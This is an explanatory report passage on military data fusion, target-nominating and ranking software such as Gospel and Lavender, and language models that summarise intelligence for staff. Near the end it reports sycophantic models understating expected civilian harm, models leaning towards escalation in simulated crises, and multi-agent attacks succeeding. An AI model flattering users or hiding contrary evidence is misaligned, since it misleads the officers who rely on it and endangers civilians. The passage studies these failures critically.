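In the late 1980s, experts and officials working for a US defence body called the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL) drew up a model to give the new field a common vocabulary. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025), a survey, describes it as the de facto standard. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), who include some of the model's developers, welcome revisions to it ("We made it up"). Their current version has five levels, which differ in what the software estimates:

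- Level 0: signals and features, such as a patch of pixels or a train of radio pulses.
- Level 1: individual objects, including where a launcher is, how fast it is moving and what type it is.
- Level 2: relations among objects, such as whether the launcher belongs to the same unit as two lorries nearby.
- Level 3: courses of action and outcomes, such as what that unit may do next and what harm it could cause.
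- Level 4: the state of the fusion system itself, such as whether a radar is out of alignment.

Software does not have to work through the levels in numerical order, and can go straight from raw measurements to a judgement about the situation. Llinas, Bowman and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* that every level involves the same three jobs: preparing the data, associating it and estimating something from it.

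Preparation means converting every report about the launcher beside the barn to the same clock, map and units. If a drone's clock is only 30 seconds out, a lorry driving at 60 km/h will appear 500 metres from where it was.

Association means deciding which reports concern the same object. Suppose a direction-finder places a radio transmitter within two kilometres of the barn, and the map already shows four vehicles in that area. The software estimates where each vehicle was at the time of the intercept and compares those positions with the report. It may then assign the intercept to one vehicle or divide it among several in proportion to how likely each is to be the source.

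Once the software has matched two reports, it can combine their positions. If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each report by its precision, which is one divided by its variance, P (the square of the typical error):

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Merging two reports with a typical error of 100 metres each can reduce the error to about 71 metres. Engineers often merge position reports with a Kalman filter, which also predicts how the object moves between reports. To combine evidence about what the object is, they can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability. The staff also want to know what the launcher is part of and what its crew is about to do, which the software assesses at levels 2 and 3.

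### Where estimation gives way to judgement

Alignment and position estimation are well understood, and engineers can test them by driving a vehicle with a known position past the sensors. Association also works well when objects are far apart. Blom, Yang and Bar-Shalom (2023) describe ARTAS, a tracking system that air traffic controllers use in 43 member states of Eurocontrol. It works even though radar reports typically omit the aircraft's identity and sometimes give the wrong one, but its developers had to replace an early method that could merge neighbouring tracks. Airliners keep apart and their pilots want controllers to see them, so association is harder for a valley full of lorries, some of them hiding.

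Identification depends partly on judgement. The rule for combining evidence is exact, but somebody has to assign a number to how strongly each report suggests a launcher. That number can change with terrain and weather, as a detector's error rates do.

Judgement matters most when the software infers the wider situation. Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* includes scene understanding and the analysis of an adversary's force structure in level 2. Passmore's *Reclassifying Fusion* explains that relations need different methods from single objects because there are so many possible combinations. Four numbers are enough to describe a vehicle's position and velocity on a map. But ten vehicles form 45 pairs, and if each pair may or may not be working together, there are about 35 trillion possible arrangements. Software can't choose among them without assumptions about how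 enemy units usually behave.

Steinberg and colleagues point out that numerical methods can also be used at the higher levels. The results at those levels are harder to check, because engineers can survey the position of a test vehicle but no instrument records what a crew intended. A screen may still show "80 per cent" for both a vehicle's type and its hostile intent.

### Counting one report three times

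In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the report arrived. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report would be if the launcher were there than if it were not. If a source reports a launcher in 90 per cent of cases where there is one and in 10 per cent of cases where there is none, its report of a launcher has a likelihood ratio of 9.

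Suppose the staff give a barn a 10 per cent chance of hiding a launcher, which is odds of 1 to 9. A report that multiplies the odds by nine brings them to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. A second, independent report of the same quality brings them to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, and a third brings them to 81 to 1, or almost 99 per cent.

If a single report reaches the staff by two routes, the chance that the barn holds a launcher is still 50 per cent. Software that treats the two copies as independent reports will put it at 90 per cent, and with three copies it will give almost 99 per cent. If three copies of a single report came in for each of 100 such barns, the staff would expect 99 launchers and find about 50.

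Many reports overlap only partly. To combine them exactly, a system multiplies the current odds by the likelihood ratio of the second report given the first. For a copy, this ratio is 1, because the copy would have arrived whether or not there was a launcher. For two detectors that examined the same image, it might be 1.5, which would raise the probability from 50 to 60 per cent. Even images from two satellites are not fully independent if the adversary has built a decoy, since both satellites will photograph it.

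In a network, reports from different sensors are likely to overlap. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives three reasons why streams of measurements may be correlated. Unpredictable movements of the tracked object may throw off several estimates at once, the estimates may start from the same map or prior, or one stream may already include measurements from the other.

The same detection can be counted twice without anyone making an obvious mistake. Suppose a drone unit sends a detection to a brigade and to an intelligence centre. The centre includes it in a summary, and the brigade receives the summary as a new report. Engineers call this reuse of common information "data incest".

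Two stations can also keep sending each other their estimates, and *State Estimation* (2026) calls the result circular reasoning. Suppose two headquarters have each independently located the launcher to within about 100 metres. After they exchange estimates, both can correctly claim an error of 71 metres. If they exchange again and each treats the other's figure as new, both will claim 50 metres. After ten exchanges they will claim about 3 metres, although the actual error is still 71 metres.

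### A cautious way to merge

The most direct remedy is to remove the information two estimates share before merging them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that stations, where possible, exchange only the new information from each measurement, not their whole estimates. It also recommends checking whether errors are larger than the software estimates, which can reveal a correlation the designers overlooked. But according to *Decentralized Data Fusion*, by Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, keeping track of the shared information is generally cumbersome or even impossible.

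Covariance intersection does not require anyone to keep track of it. Noack, Sijs and colleagues credit the method to Julier and Uhlmann (1997). It merges two estimates, x₁ and x₂, each of which has a covariance matrix, P₁ or P₂, describing the size and direction of its likely errors:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

P⁻¹x = ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software picks the value that minimizes the merged covariance P. Without the weights, these would be the formulas for independent estimates. Because the weights add up to one, merging an estimate with a copy of itself returns the same estimate with the same error. The two headquarters could therefore exchange estimates indefinitely without claiming false precision. If neither input understates its error, the merged estimate will not either, whatever the correlation between the inputs.

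Covariance intersection loses precision when the inputs really are independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion would halve the variance, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. Similarly, the two headquarters would have to report an uncertainty of 100 metres after their first exchange, when 71 metres would have been correct.

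For a single quantity, such as distance along a road, covariance intersection never gives a smaller error estimate than the better of its two inputs. It helps more when the inputs are precise in different directions. Suppose one sensor has a typical error of 10 metres east to west and 100 metres north to south, and another has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a typical error of about 14 metres in each direction, compared with just under 10 if the staff could assume that the two sensors' errors were independent.

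*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) found the method's error bound "very conservative" in a numerical example, though the paper was proposing a rival method. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) refines the method by using the correlated parts of the errors, such as disturbances that all the observers of an object share.

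A conservative estimate of a target's position, which allows for a larger error, can increase the risk to people nearby. Widening the radius from 71 to 100 metres doubles the area in which the target might be. The staff may respond by sending another drone, but they may also choose a larger weapon to cover the wider area.

These formulas are for positions. A similar rule for identity raises each station's odds to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results. If two stations both put the probability of a launcher at 50 per cent, the merged estimate stays at 50 per cent however often they exchange estimates.

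### Wrong matches, old entries and lost corrections

Covariance intersection assumes that both estimates describe the same object, so it does not protect against wrongly matching estimates of different objects. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, imagines a track (the record of a moving object) that evidence identifies as an adversary. The track later crosses that of a civilian craft, and when the two separate it is unclear which is which. An officer who does not know that the identification was made before the tracks crossed may attack the civilian craft.

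Farrell proposes that the software keep a history of such ambiguities and attach the uncertain identification to both tracks until new evidence arrives. If one craft then turns out to be civilian, the software can deduce that the other is the adversary. The deduction is useful, but it fails if the original identification was wrong or a third craft was present at the crossing.

Merging can also fail when the true answer is missing from the list of possibilities. Farrell uses a well-known puzzle in which one doctor thinks a patient has a 99 per cent chance of migraine and a 1 per cent chance of stroke, and a second doctor says 99 per cent allergies and 1 per cent stroke. Standard methods of combining these opinions give a 100 per cent chance of stroke, because it is the only diagnosis neither doctor ruled out. Farrell's preferred method assigns 99.99 per cent to something neither doctor considered.

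Much of the paradox arises because each doctor gave the other's favoured diagnosis a probability of zero. If each had given 98 per cent to their own favoured diagnosis and 1 per cent to each of the other two, Bayes' rule with equal priors would put the chance of a stroke at about 0.5 per cent. The problem still matters for targeting, because a system with no category for a field hospital effectively gives that possibility a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

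Llinas and colleagues note that fusion software can reject new information that contradicts background knowledge the designers treated as absolutely reliable. They also warn that most common fusion rules assume all sources are equally reliable.

Suppose a database gives a 99.9 per cent probability that a building is a barracks, and a new image favours civilian use with a likelihood ratio of 20. The image lowers the probability of a barracks only to 98 per cent. But if the entry is ten years old, and 3 per cent of barracks pass permanently into civilian use each year, the starting probability should be about 74 per cent, and the same image would reduce it to 12 per cent. Software that ignores the age of the entry will therefore report that the building is almost certainly a barracks when it is probably in civilian use.

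Correcting an entry in one database does not correct the copies in others, so staff may keep working from an old target spreadsheet. The problem comes up again with the Minab strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the data needed for air tasking and ammunition supply is held only by individual units, often in spreadsheets.

Merging reports makes errors harder to correct. To withdraw a mistaken report with a likelihood ratio of 9, the staff have to divide the odds by nine once for each time the software counted it, so they need to know the count. An uncorrected copy in another headquarters may also come back through the network as a new report and undo the correction.

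### "Confirmed by three sources"

Suppose a launcher's record shows a probability of 99 per cent and the words "confirmed by three sources". Several different histories could have produced this record, given the prior of 10 per cent and the likelihood ratio of 9 used above. The last column of the table gives the correct probability if the image had never existed.

| What happened | Probability on screen | Correct probability | Correct probability without the image |
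|---|---|---|---|
| One image arrived by three routes | 99% | 50% | 10% |
| One image arrived by two routes, along with an independent radio intercept | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| An image, an intercept and a patrol's report arrived, all independent | 99% | 99% | 90% |

An officer looking at the screen cannot tell which of these happened, because the software multiplied three numbers together and she cannot work out from the product where they came from. She would need a list of the original reports.

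An investigator trying to measure the image's influence would have the same difficulty. In the first case, the image accounted for everything on the screen beyond the prior. In the third, the staff would probably have reached the same conclusion without it.

The problem grows as systems merge more steps. According to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), one complex system can combine several analyses into a single output. The user then judges only whether to rely on the system. The ICRC suggests designing systems so that users can check an output against another source of information. This is sensible, but the check adds little if the other source's information comes from the same image.

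A fuller remedy is to preserve provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. Each original report could carry a unique number, and each merged record could list the numbers of all the reports used to make it. When the software merged two records, it would combine their lists and count each report once. As early as 2004, Llinas and colleagues argued that successful fusion also depends on services that supply the "pedigree" and context of data.

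Recent methods preserve parts of this history. Farrell's software stores past tracks as compact segments and records when they were ambiguous, so it can match a late image to the right object. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* argues for measuring correlation instead of only guarding against it. If the two headquarters knew that their first estimates were independent, they could give the merged estimate an uncertainty of 71 metres instead of 100.

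Public research on double counting is mostly mathematical, and much of it comes from robotics. It explains well how the error arises but offers little evidence of how often it occurs in a system such as MSS.

Report numbers would catch exact copies, but they would not show that two detectors had learned from the same mislabelled pictures. The list would also have to identify each detector's training data. An intelligence agency may not want recipients to know where its report came from. A random number could let them spot a duplicate without identifying the source, but every component in the chain would have to pass it on. If one owner's software dropped the number, later components could not recognise the duplicate, and an audit log built on their records would show two sources instead of one.

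## How software nominates and ranks targets

Even when a merged record correctly shows a launcher beside a barn, someone still has to propose the launcher as a target, rank it against other proposals and choose a weapon for it. Software that helps with any of these steps is a recommender, meaning that it selects or orders options for a user. Nominating candidates, ranking them and matching them to weapons or units are separate jobs that need different inputs and go wrong in different ways, even if one screen shows the results of all three.

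### Nominating candidates

The simplest way to nominate targets is by rule. Software might list as a proposed target every vehicle whose merged record gives at least an 80 per cent probability that it is a rocket launcher. Anyone who knows the rule can see why a vehicle is on the list.

Rules work badly when nobody can write down what to look for, as with a hidden weapons store or a fighter who wears no uniform. Developers then train a model on known examples. The model scores how closely each building or person resembles those examples, and the software proposes the ones above a threshold. The inputs can be very broad. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an Israeli targeting directorate that combines drone footage, intercepted communications, open-source information and data on how people move.

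An intelligence service usually has a list of people it believes belong to an armed group, but no reliable list of people who do not. Positive-unlabelled learning is a method for this situation. Developers train the model on the listed people and on everyone else, without saying which of the others are members. The model learns how likely a person with certain characteristics is to be on the list. If the listed people are a random sample of all members, then for anyone with those characteristics:

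P(listed) = c × P(member)

Here c is the share of all members who are on the list. Suppose the model gives a man a 10 per cent chance of being listed. His chance of being a member is 50 per cent if the list covers a fifth of the members, but 20 per cent if it covers half. The service has to estimate c, because nobody can count the members it doesn't know about.

The list is also unlikely to be a random sample. Services tend to know more about commanders than about new recruits, so a model may end up flagging people who live like commanders. Any mistakes in the list will affect what the model learns.

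### Ranking them

A ranking model takes the nominated candidates and adds information such as the commander's priorities, the age of each report and how soon the target may move. It reduces all this to one score per candidate and sorts the candidates by score.

No way of ranking targets is neutral, because the order depends on what the software sorts by, even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a warehouse has a 90 per cent chance of holding weapons, and a suspected launcher has a 50 per cent chance of being real. Sorting by likelihood puts the warehouse first. If the staff have given weapons stores a military value of 3 and launchers a value of 8, sorting by likelihood times value puts the launcher first, by 4.0 to 2.7.

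The software produces a ranked list of candidate targets, usually without showing how close their scores were. If the staff have time to study only a hundred, they will never open the hundred-and-first, even though it may be almost identical to the hundredth. A language model may also write the description attached to each candidate, which further influences how the staff see it.

### Matching targets to weapons

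Operations researchers have studied the weapon-target assignment problem since the 1950s. In its textbook form, the aim is to minimise the expected value of the targets that survive:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ)

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every weapon i

Vⱼ is the value someone has assigned to target j, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i would destroy it. The software chooses each xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 otherwise. The product is the chance that the target survives everything sent against it, assuming the weapons succeed or fail independently. The constraint prevents the software from using a weapon twice. Ten weapons and ten targets allow ten billion assignments even if every weapon is fired, so a computer is useful for choosing among them.

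The software's recommendation depends on the values people assigned to the targets beforehand. Say a battery has two missiles, each with a 60 per cent chance of destroying either a launcher or a radar, and the software tries to minimise the expected value of the targets that survive. If the staff have valued the launcher at 10 and the radar at 5, firing one missile at each leaves an expected 6, and firing both at the launcher leaves 6.6, so the software recommends one each. If they had valued the launcher at 20, one each would leave 10 and both at the launcher would leave 8.2, so the software would recommend firing both at the launcher. With the same missiles and targets, the recommendation changes once the staff value the launcher at more than two and a half times the radar.

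The formula also has no term for people near the radar, so it scores a radar on a hospital roof the same as an otherwise identical one in the desert. A designer can add a penalty for expected civilian harm, or forbid any assignment whose expected harm exceeds a limit, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty or the limit.

In late 2023, US Central Command tried a recommendation engine in exercises. According to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, Schuyler Moore, the command's technology chief, said people often did better than the engine at choosing weapons and deciding which targets to attack first. In real operations, the command used Maven to help find possible targets, but not to verify or attack them.

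Moore had good reason to praise the programme, which makes her admission more credible. But she gave no numbers, and the report does not explain how the command judged the proposals. If officers scored them by how closely they matched their own plans, a good but unfamiliar plan would have counted as a failure. The engine may also have lacked facts that the officers knew, such as which crews were exhausted. Developers have had almost three years to improve such engines, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

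### Two models and a hundred reviews

Suppose a staff has 1,000 candidate sites and time to examine 100. They can install either of two ranking models, A or B, which did equally well in tests. The models' top-100 lists share 60 sites.

The staff examine the same 60 sites whether they use model A or model B. The other 40 depend on which model is installed, because each model ranks the other's 40 too low for the staff to examine. An officer reviews every nomination in both cases, so the log will contain 100 human reviews with either model.

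Suppose models A and B each nominate 100 of the same 1,000 sites, and 60 sites appear on both lists. Two random lists of 100 would share only about ten, so the models agree quite strongly, and the overlap doesn't suggest that either is bad. The 40 sites that only A nominates may have as much military value as the 40 that only B nominates. But the choice of model matters a great deal to people who live beside those sites. If officers using one model approve 30 per cent of the shared sites and 30 per cent of the others on its list, they will approve 30 strikes, 12 of them on sites that nobody would have examined under the other model.

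Careful review does not remove this influence. Excellent officers would protect people well against bad nominations by rejecting every site that turned out to be a bakery. But they could not judge a site that never reached them, and 860 of the 1,000 sites would reach no officer under either model. The example also assumes that officers judge each file entirely on its merits. If they tend to accept machine advice, a possibility that experiments have tested, the choice of model matters even more.

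### When approvals become training data

Developers need new examples to retrain a ranking model. Records of past approvals are an obvious source because each one contains an officer's judgement, but officers judged only the targets the model presented to them.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 buildings each month and selects 100 for review. Half of the 1,000 are beside a main road, and one in five is a weapons store, whether or not it is near the road. Because of an accident in its training, the model selects 80 roadside buildings and 20 others. Within each group, it picks no better than chance. The reviewers make no mistakes, so they approve 16 roadside buildings and four others.

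The developers then retrain the model, treating approved buildings as positive examples and the rest as negative. In this data, 16 of the 500 roadside buildings are positive (3.2 per cent), compared with four of the other 500 (0.8 per cent). The retrained model will therefore score roadside buildings about four times as highly, and next month it may give all 100 places to them. If it does, the reviewers will approve 20 of those buildings and will not see any of the 100 weapons stores away from the road.

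Over the two months, 36 of the 40 buildings the officers approved were beside the road. They approved one in five of the roadside buildings they saw and one in five of the others, so the skew came from the model's selection. After retraining, an investigator looking at the approvals could easily conclude that the officers had considered roadside buildings more suspicious.

Dividing approvals by reviews would expose the error in the first month, since 16 out of 80 and four out of 20 are both 20%. This requires a record of what the officers saw as well as what they approved. The calculation does not help in the second month, when they saw no buildings away from the road. The staff would have to reserve some reviews for buildings picked at random, which is hard to ask of people already short of time.

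### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known cases of software that nominates targets are two Israeli systems used in Gaza after Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, deals with buildings and other structures, and Lavender deals with people. Almost everything public about how officers used them comes from anonymous sources or the Israeli military, and the two accounts conflict.

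The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* summarises a 2023 investigation by the Israeli online magazine +972, which reported that Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), which relies here on media reports, Gospel's target categories include tunnels and other military targets, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas.

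The Israeli military says that Gospel merges data from many sources and suggests physical objects for an analyst to focus on (IDF, 2024). It says the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says the claim that AI selects targets autonomously is completely false.

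The accounts of Gospel differ mainly over how thoroughly people examined its suggestions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Suggesting which buildings deserve an analyst's attention is nomination in the sense used here. If analysts cannot study every building in Gaza, the suggestions affect which ones become targets, even if every analyst follows the procedure exactly.

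Northeast Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes a military statement that Gospel's goal is "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A rising rate of agreement could mean that the system had become better at finding real targets, that analysts had started to accept whatever it suggested, or that developers had retrained it on the analysts' approvals. The military says its tools use intelligence that analysts have already categorised, but neither side has established whether approvals are used in training.

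The dispute over Lavender is sharper. Abraham's (2024) investigation *'Lavender'*, for +972 and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the system learned the characteristics of known militants and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People set the rating at which someone became a target.

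That threshold changed over time. A senior officer identified as B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number changed constantly depending on "where you set the bar". On days when they ran short of targets, he said, they attacked at a lower threshold because superiors were shouting for more. When the threshold was low enough, the system began to propose police officers and civil defence workers as targets.

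The sources also described an accuracy check. About two weeks into the war, after staff had manually checked several hundred of Lavender's selections and found 90 per cent of them correct, the army approved its sweeping use. Chance matters little in a sample of that size. With 300 people, the margin of error would be about three and a half percentage points. There are more serious doubts about what the 90 per cent refers to:

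- The staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. B. took the other 10 per cent to be people outside its military wing, which is a different test. Another source said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants.
- The figure applies to the threshold at the time of the check. If the army later doubled the list by lowering the bar, and only 60 per cent of the added names were correct, accuracy for the whole list would fall to 75 per cent.
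- The staff presumably judged each person from the same kinds of surveillance data that Lavender used. If a phone had changed hands without anyone noticing, both could have made the same mistake.

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but this is only a rough guide to the number of errors. The two figures may come from different thresholds, and being marked did not always lead to a strike.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to confirm from the voice that the person was a man. At that speed, five officers could check all 37,000 names in about one working week. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but B. said most errors arose because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking for a male voice would miss nearly all of those errors.

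Abraham's sources also described a form of weapon matching. Three of them said that the army attacked junior operatives only with unguided bombs, to save more expensive ones, and did not attack those who lived in high-rise buildings because that would have required a more precise bomb. If this is right, the army chose the weapon based on the target's low value, and that choice increased the danger to everyone else in the house. No public source establishes that software made these matches. An older Israeli system, Fire Factory, is closer to a tool for matching weapons to targets. Sylvia (2025) writes that the military first used it in combat in 2021, to analyse large amounts of data for the rapid planning of air strikes.

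The Israeli military rejects most of this account. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. It says analysts must verify every target independently, that officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided.

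The denial that any such predictive system is in use is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers had said before the war. Human Rights Watch reports that in February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that used positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. Abraham quotes the same unit's AI commander as saying in a 2023 lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". This is good evidence that the military had a scoring system of roughly the kind the six officers described, but it does not show how officers used one after 7 October.

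Human Rights Watch also objects that applying positive-unlabelled learning to a whole population relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork". This criticism is a little harsh on the method but fair about its assumptions in this case. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If so, the known militants were probably not a random sample of all militants, and the system would have been least reliable for the junior members who reportedly made up most of its list.

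The claims about review times and thresholds remain unverified. The military describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they say happened, so the rules could exist and still have had little effect. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, the military had not answered the detailed questions the organisation sent in May 2024. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military gives them access to its systems.

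The military's claims of success are no easier to check. In a statement reported by The Jerusalem Post, it said that, if anything, its tools had "minimized collateral damage". Testing that claim would require comparing strikes it planned with the tools to similar strikes it planned without them.

### Filtering by software and by staff

Behavioural economists call the arrangement of a set of options, such as the order of dishes in a canteen, "choice architecture". Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, applies the idea to military decision support. A system that determines which targets a commander sees, and in what order, can influence the decision without taking away any of the commander's authority. Woodcock is especially concerned about designs that remove friction, because an officer who has to stop and ask a question is exercising judgement.

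Her argument is strongest where a recommendation turns a judgement into a number. According to *The influence of AI decision-support systems on legal assessments* (2023), a summary of her work by her employer, the Asser Institute, she holds that current systems cannot reproduce the way people use context and values to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. She adds that the systems' outputs reflect correlations, which people may mistake for causes. In a University of Amsterdam interview, *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), she says people often see AI as objective and so rely on it uncritically, and that its opacity makes it hard for them to intervene.

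Human staffs also filter and rank targets. Staff officers have always decided which files reach the commander, and they can favour an option by putting it at the top of the page. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that software is not new to this work. Human filtering can also be worse than software's. B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

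A model's list should be compared with another list, since that is usually the alternative. Two human teams ranking the same 1,000 sites might well have no more than 60 sites in common in their top 100s. If so, the choice of model would matter about as much as the choice of team.

But software can spread one bias much further than a staff can, because every headquarters using the same model will miss the same sites, while separate staffs will have different blind spots. A commander can also ask a staff officer what he left out and why, but a model with thousands of inputs may offer no comparable explanation. Software does have one large advantage over a staff, because engineers can rerun it with a different threshold and see what changes.

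B.'s defence of the machine is also more limited than he suggests. Even if Lavender scored people without anger, by his account officers under intense pressure decided how high a score was enough.

General comparisons between humans and AI are of limited use. Woodcock and her colleague Klaudia Klonowska take a similar view in the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation*, which calls for close attention to how particular people and machines interact. For Gospel, that would mean finding out which buildings the analysts would have studied without its suggestions.

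## What language models add between the data and the staff

The detectors, fusion software and ranking models described so far produce boxes, positions and scores, but staff officers mostly work with text, such as reports, target descriptions and one-page briefs. A language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word, can turn those outputs into text. What it writes can mislead the staff even when every statement in it is true.

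### The jobs they do

In MSS, language models run through a layer that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents describing several of its tools. Maven Threads works on documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organisation's information and software. Another feature helps staff handle the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action (possible plans).

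Such systems commonly use retrieval to answer a question from a large store of documents. A search program picks the passages closest in meaning to the question, and the language model writes an answer from them. Even an important report cannot affect the answer if the search leaves it out.

A language model can also pass subtasks to other software. It might get a route from a mapping tool, query a fuel database and then revise the route. Engineers call a system that works in this kind of loop an agent.

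### Where two designs put the human approval

Public descriptions of MSS do not show how its language models fit into a whole planning process, but two proposals from 2026 do. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, set out a South Korean design that follows the steps of army planning:

1. A language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the unit's tasks and purpose.
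2. Other models analyse images, speech and sensor data, and the system merges the results into a map of enemy forces.
3. The system generates several plans and plays each one against the enemy's most likely plan in a simulated wargame.
4. It compares the plans on measures such as probability of success and expected damage, and recommends one. The commander makes the decision.

The commander has final authority, but the first step, identifying the tasks in an order, already requires judgement. An order states some tasks outright, such as seizing a hill, and implies others, such as securing the road to it. Park and colleagues define implied tasks as those the commander identifies by his own judgement, yet their design has the language model extract both kinds. If the model misses an implied task, every plan that is wargamed and offered to the commander will lack it. Park and colleagues warn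 that this step needs more precision than any other.

The enemy map uses solid lines for units that sensors have observed and dashed lines for units whose positions a model has estimated from terrain and enemy doctrine. This is a sensible safeguard, but it is lost if a later text summary mentions only "an artillery battery behind the ridge", because the reader can't tell whether the battery was observed or estimated.

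The second design comes from Brazil. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, describe a coordinating agent that splits a request into subtasks and gives them to specialised agents, each with access to only some data and tools. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operations or weapons before it takes effect, and the recommendation must come with a justification that the user can trace to its sources.

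Requiring an officer to approve actions would probably stop an agent from launching anything by itself, but it does not control the searches that come first. For example, the coordinating agent might have one agent look for signs of military activity at a site and never have another look for signs of civilian use. Nobody has to approve that choice, and the officer sees only its result.

Neither team reports a working prototype, so these papers are evidence of how engineers think such systems should work, not of how well they work. Manson's account of MSS suggests that approval points in real systems also move. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she said MSS's developers counted six points in a decision cycle where humans were present. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and the human role was becoming supervisory at one. Her reporting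 on this dates from 2023 and 2024.

### How a true summary misleads

Suppose the staff hold four reports about a warehouse:

- A detector marked three lorries outside it last night, with a confidence score of 0.55.
- An informant heard from a cousin that fighters keep rockets there.
- An intercepted call mentioned "the store by the mill". The district has two mills.
- A patrol went inside eight weeks ago and found flour.

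A language model might produce this summary: "A detector flagged three lorries at the warehouse last night. A human source reports rockets there, and an intercepted call mentions a store by the mill." Every statement is accurate, but an officer who reads only the summary will think the case is much stronger than it is.

The summary's most serious fault is that it omits the flour. A person who checked each sentence against its source would not catch this, because no sentence is wrong. They would have to read the reports that the summary does not cite.

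The summary also omits two caveats, the cousin and the second mill. Caveats are more likely to be lost when a report is summarised several times on its way up. If each summary keeps a caveat 90 per cent of the time, the caveat has a 66 per cent chance of remaining after four summaries.

The summary also presents all three pieces of evidence in the same confident tone, although they differ greatly in strength. Nothing in it indicates how low the probability is that the call is about weapons in this warehouse. If the call is equally likely to refer to either mill, and there is a 60 per cent chance that "store" means a weapons store, that probability is 30 per cent.

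Finally, the answer depends on how the question is worded. An officer who asks "What is this warehouse used for?" will probably be told about the flour. One who asks "What evidence is there of weapons in this warehouse?" may not be, because the search looks for passages about weapons and the model tends to accept the question's premise. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a system that understates expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission.

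Manson told Bateman that users can have a model check its answer before showing it. The check may catch a claim that the sources do not support, but it will not recover the patrol's report if it uses the same retrieved passages.

It is not publicly known how often any of this happens in military work. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that researchers have observed sycophancy in experiments with leading models, but they give no rates. They also cite simulated nuclear crises in which such models leaned strongly towards escalation under time pressure. Braga and colleagues cite 2026 research in which agents did markedly worse as tasks grew longer, partly because they lost earlier information. They also cite tests in which attacks on groups of agents succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time without adequate safeguards. These results justify caution about long chains of agents, but none of them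 measures how often a summary of intelligence reports drops a caveat, which a staff relying on that summary would most need to know.

Braga and colleagues propose measuring a future prototype's traceability, the share of recommendations that come with a complete chain of evidence. The warehouse summary could score perfectly, since all three of its claims have a source. To detect omitted evidence, examiners would also need to plant contrary reports and count how many reach the reader.

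A summary can also be mistaken for new evidence. If staff save the warehouse summary in the same document store, a later search may return it alongside the informant's report, and the model may treat them as two sources. This is the double counting described earlier, but it is harder to detect because the summary is worded differently from the report.

### A rationale is not a record

A target file must give a reason for each nomination, and a language model can draft one in seconds. The draft may be accurate and well sourced but still not describe what led to the nomination.

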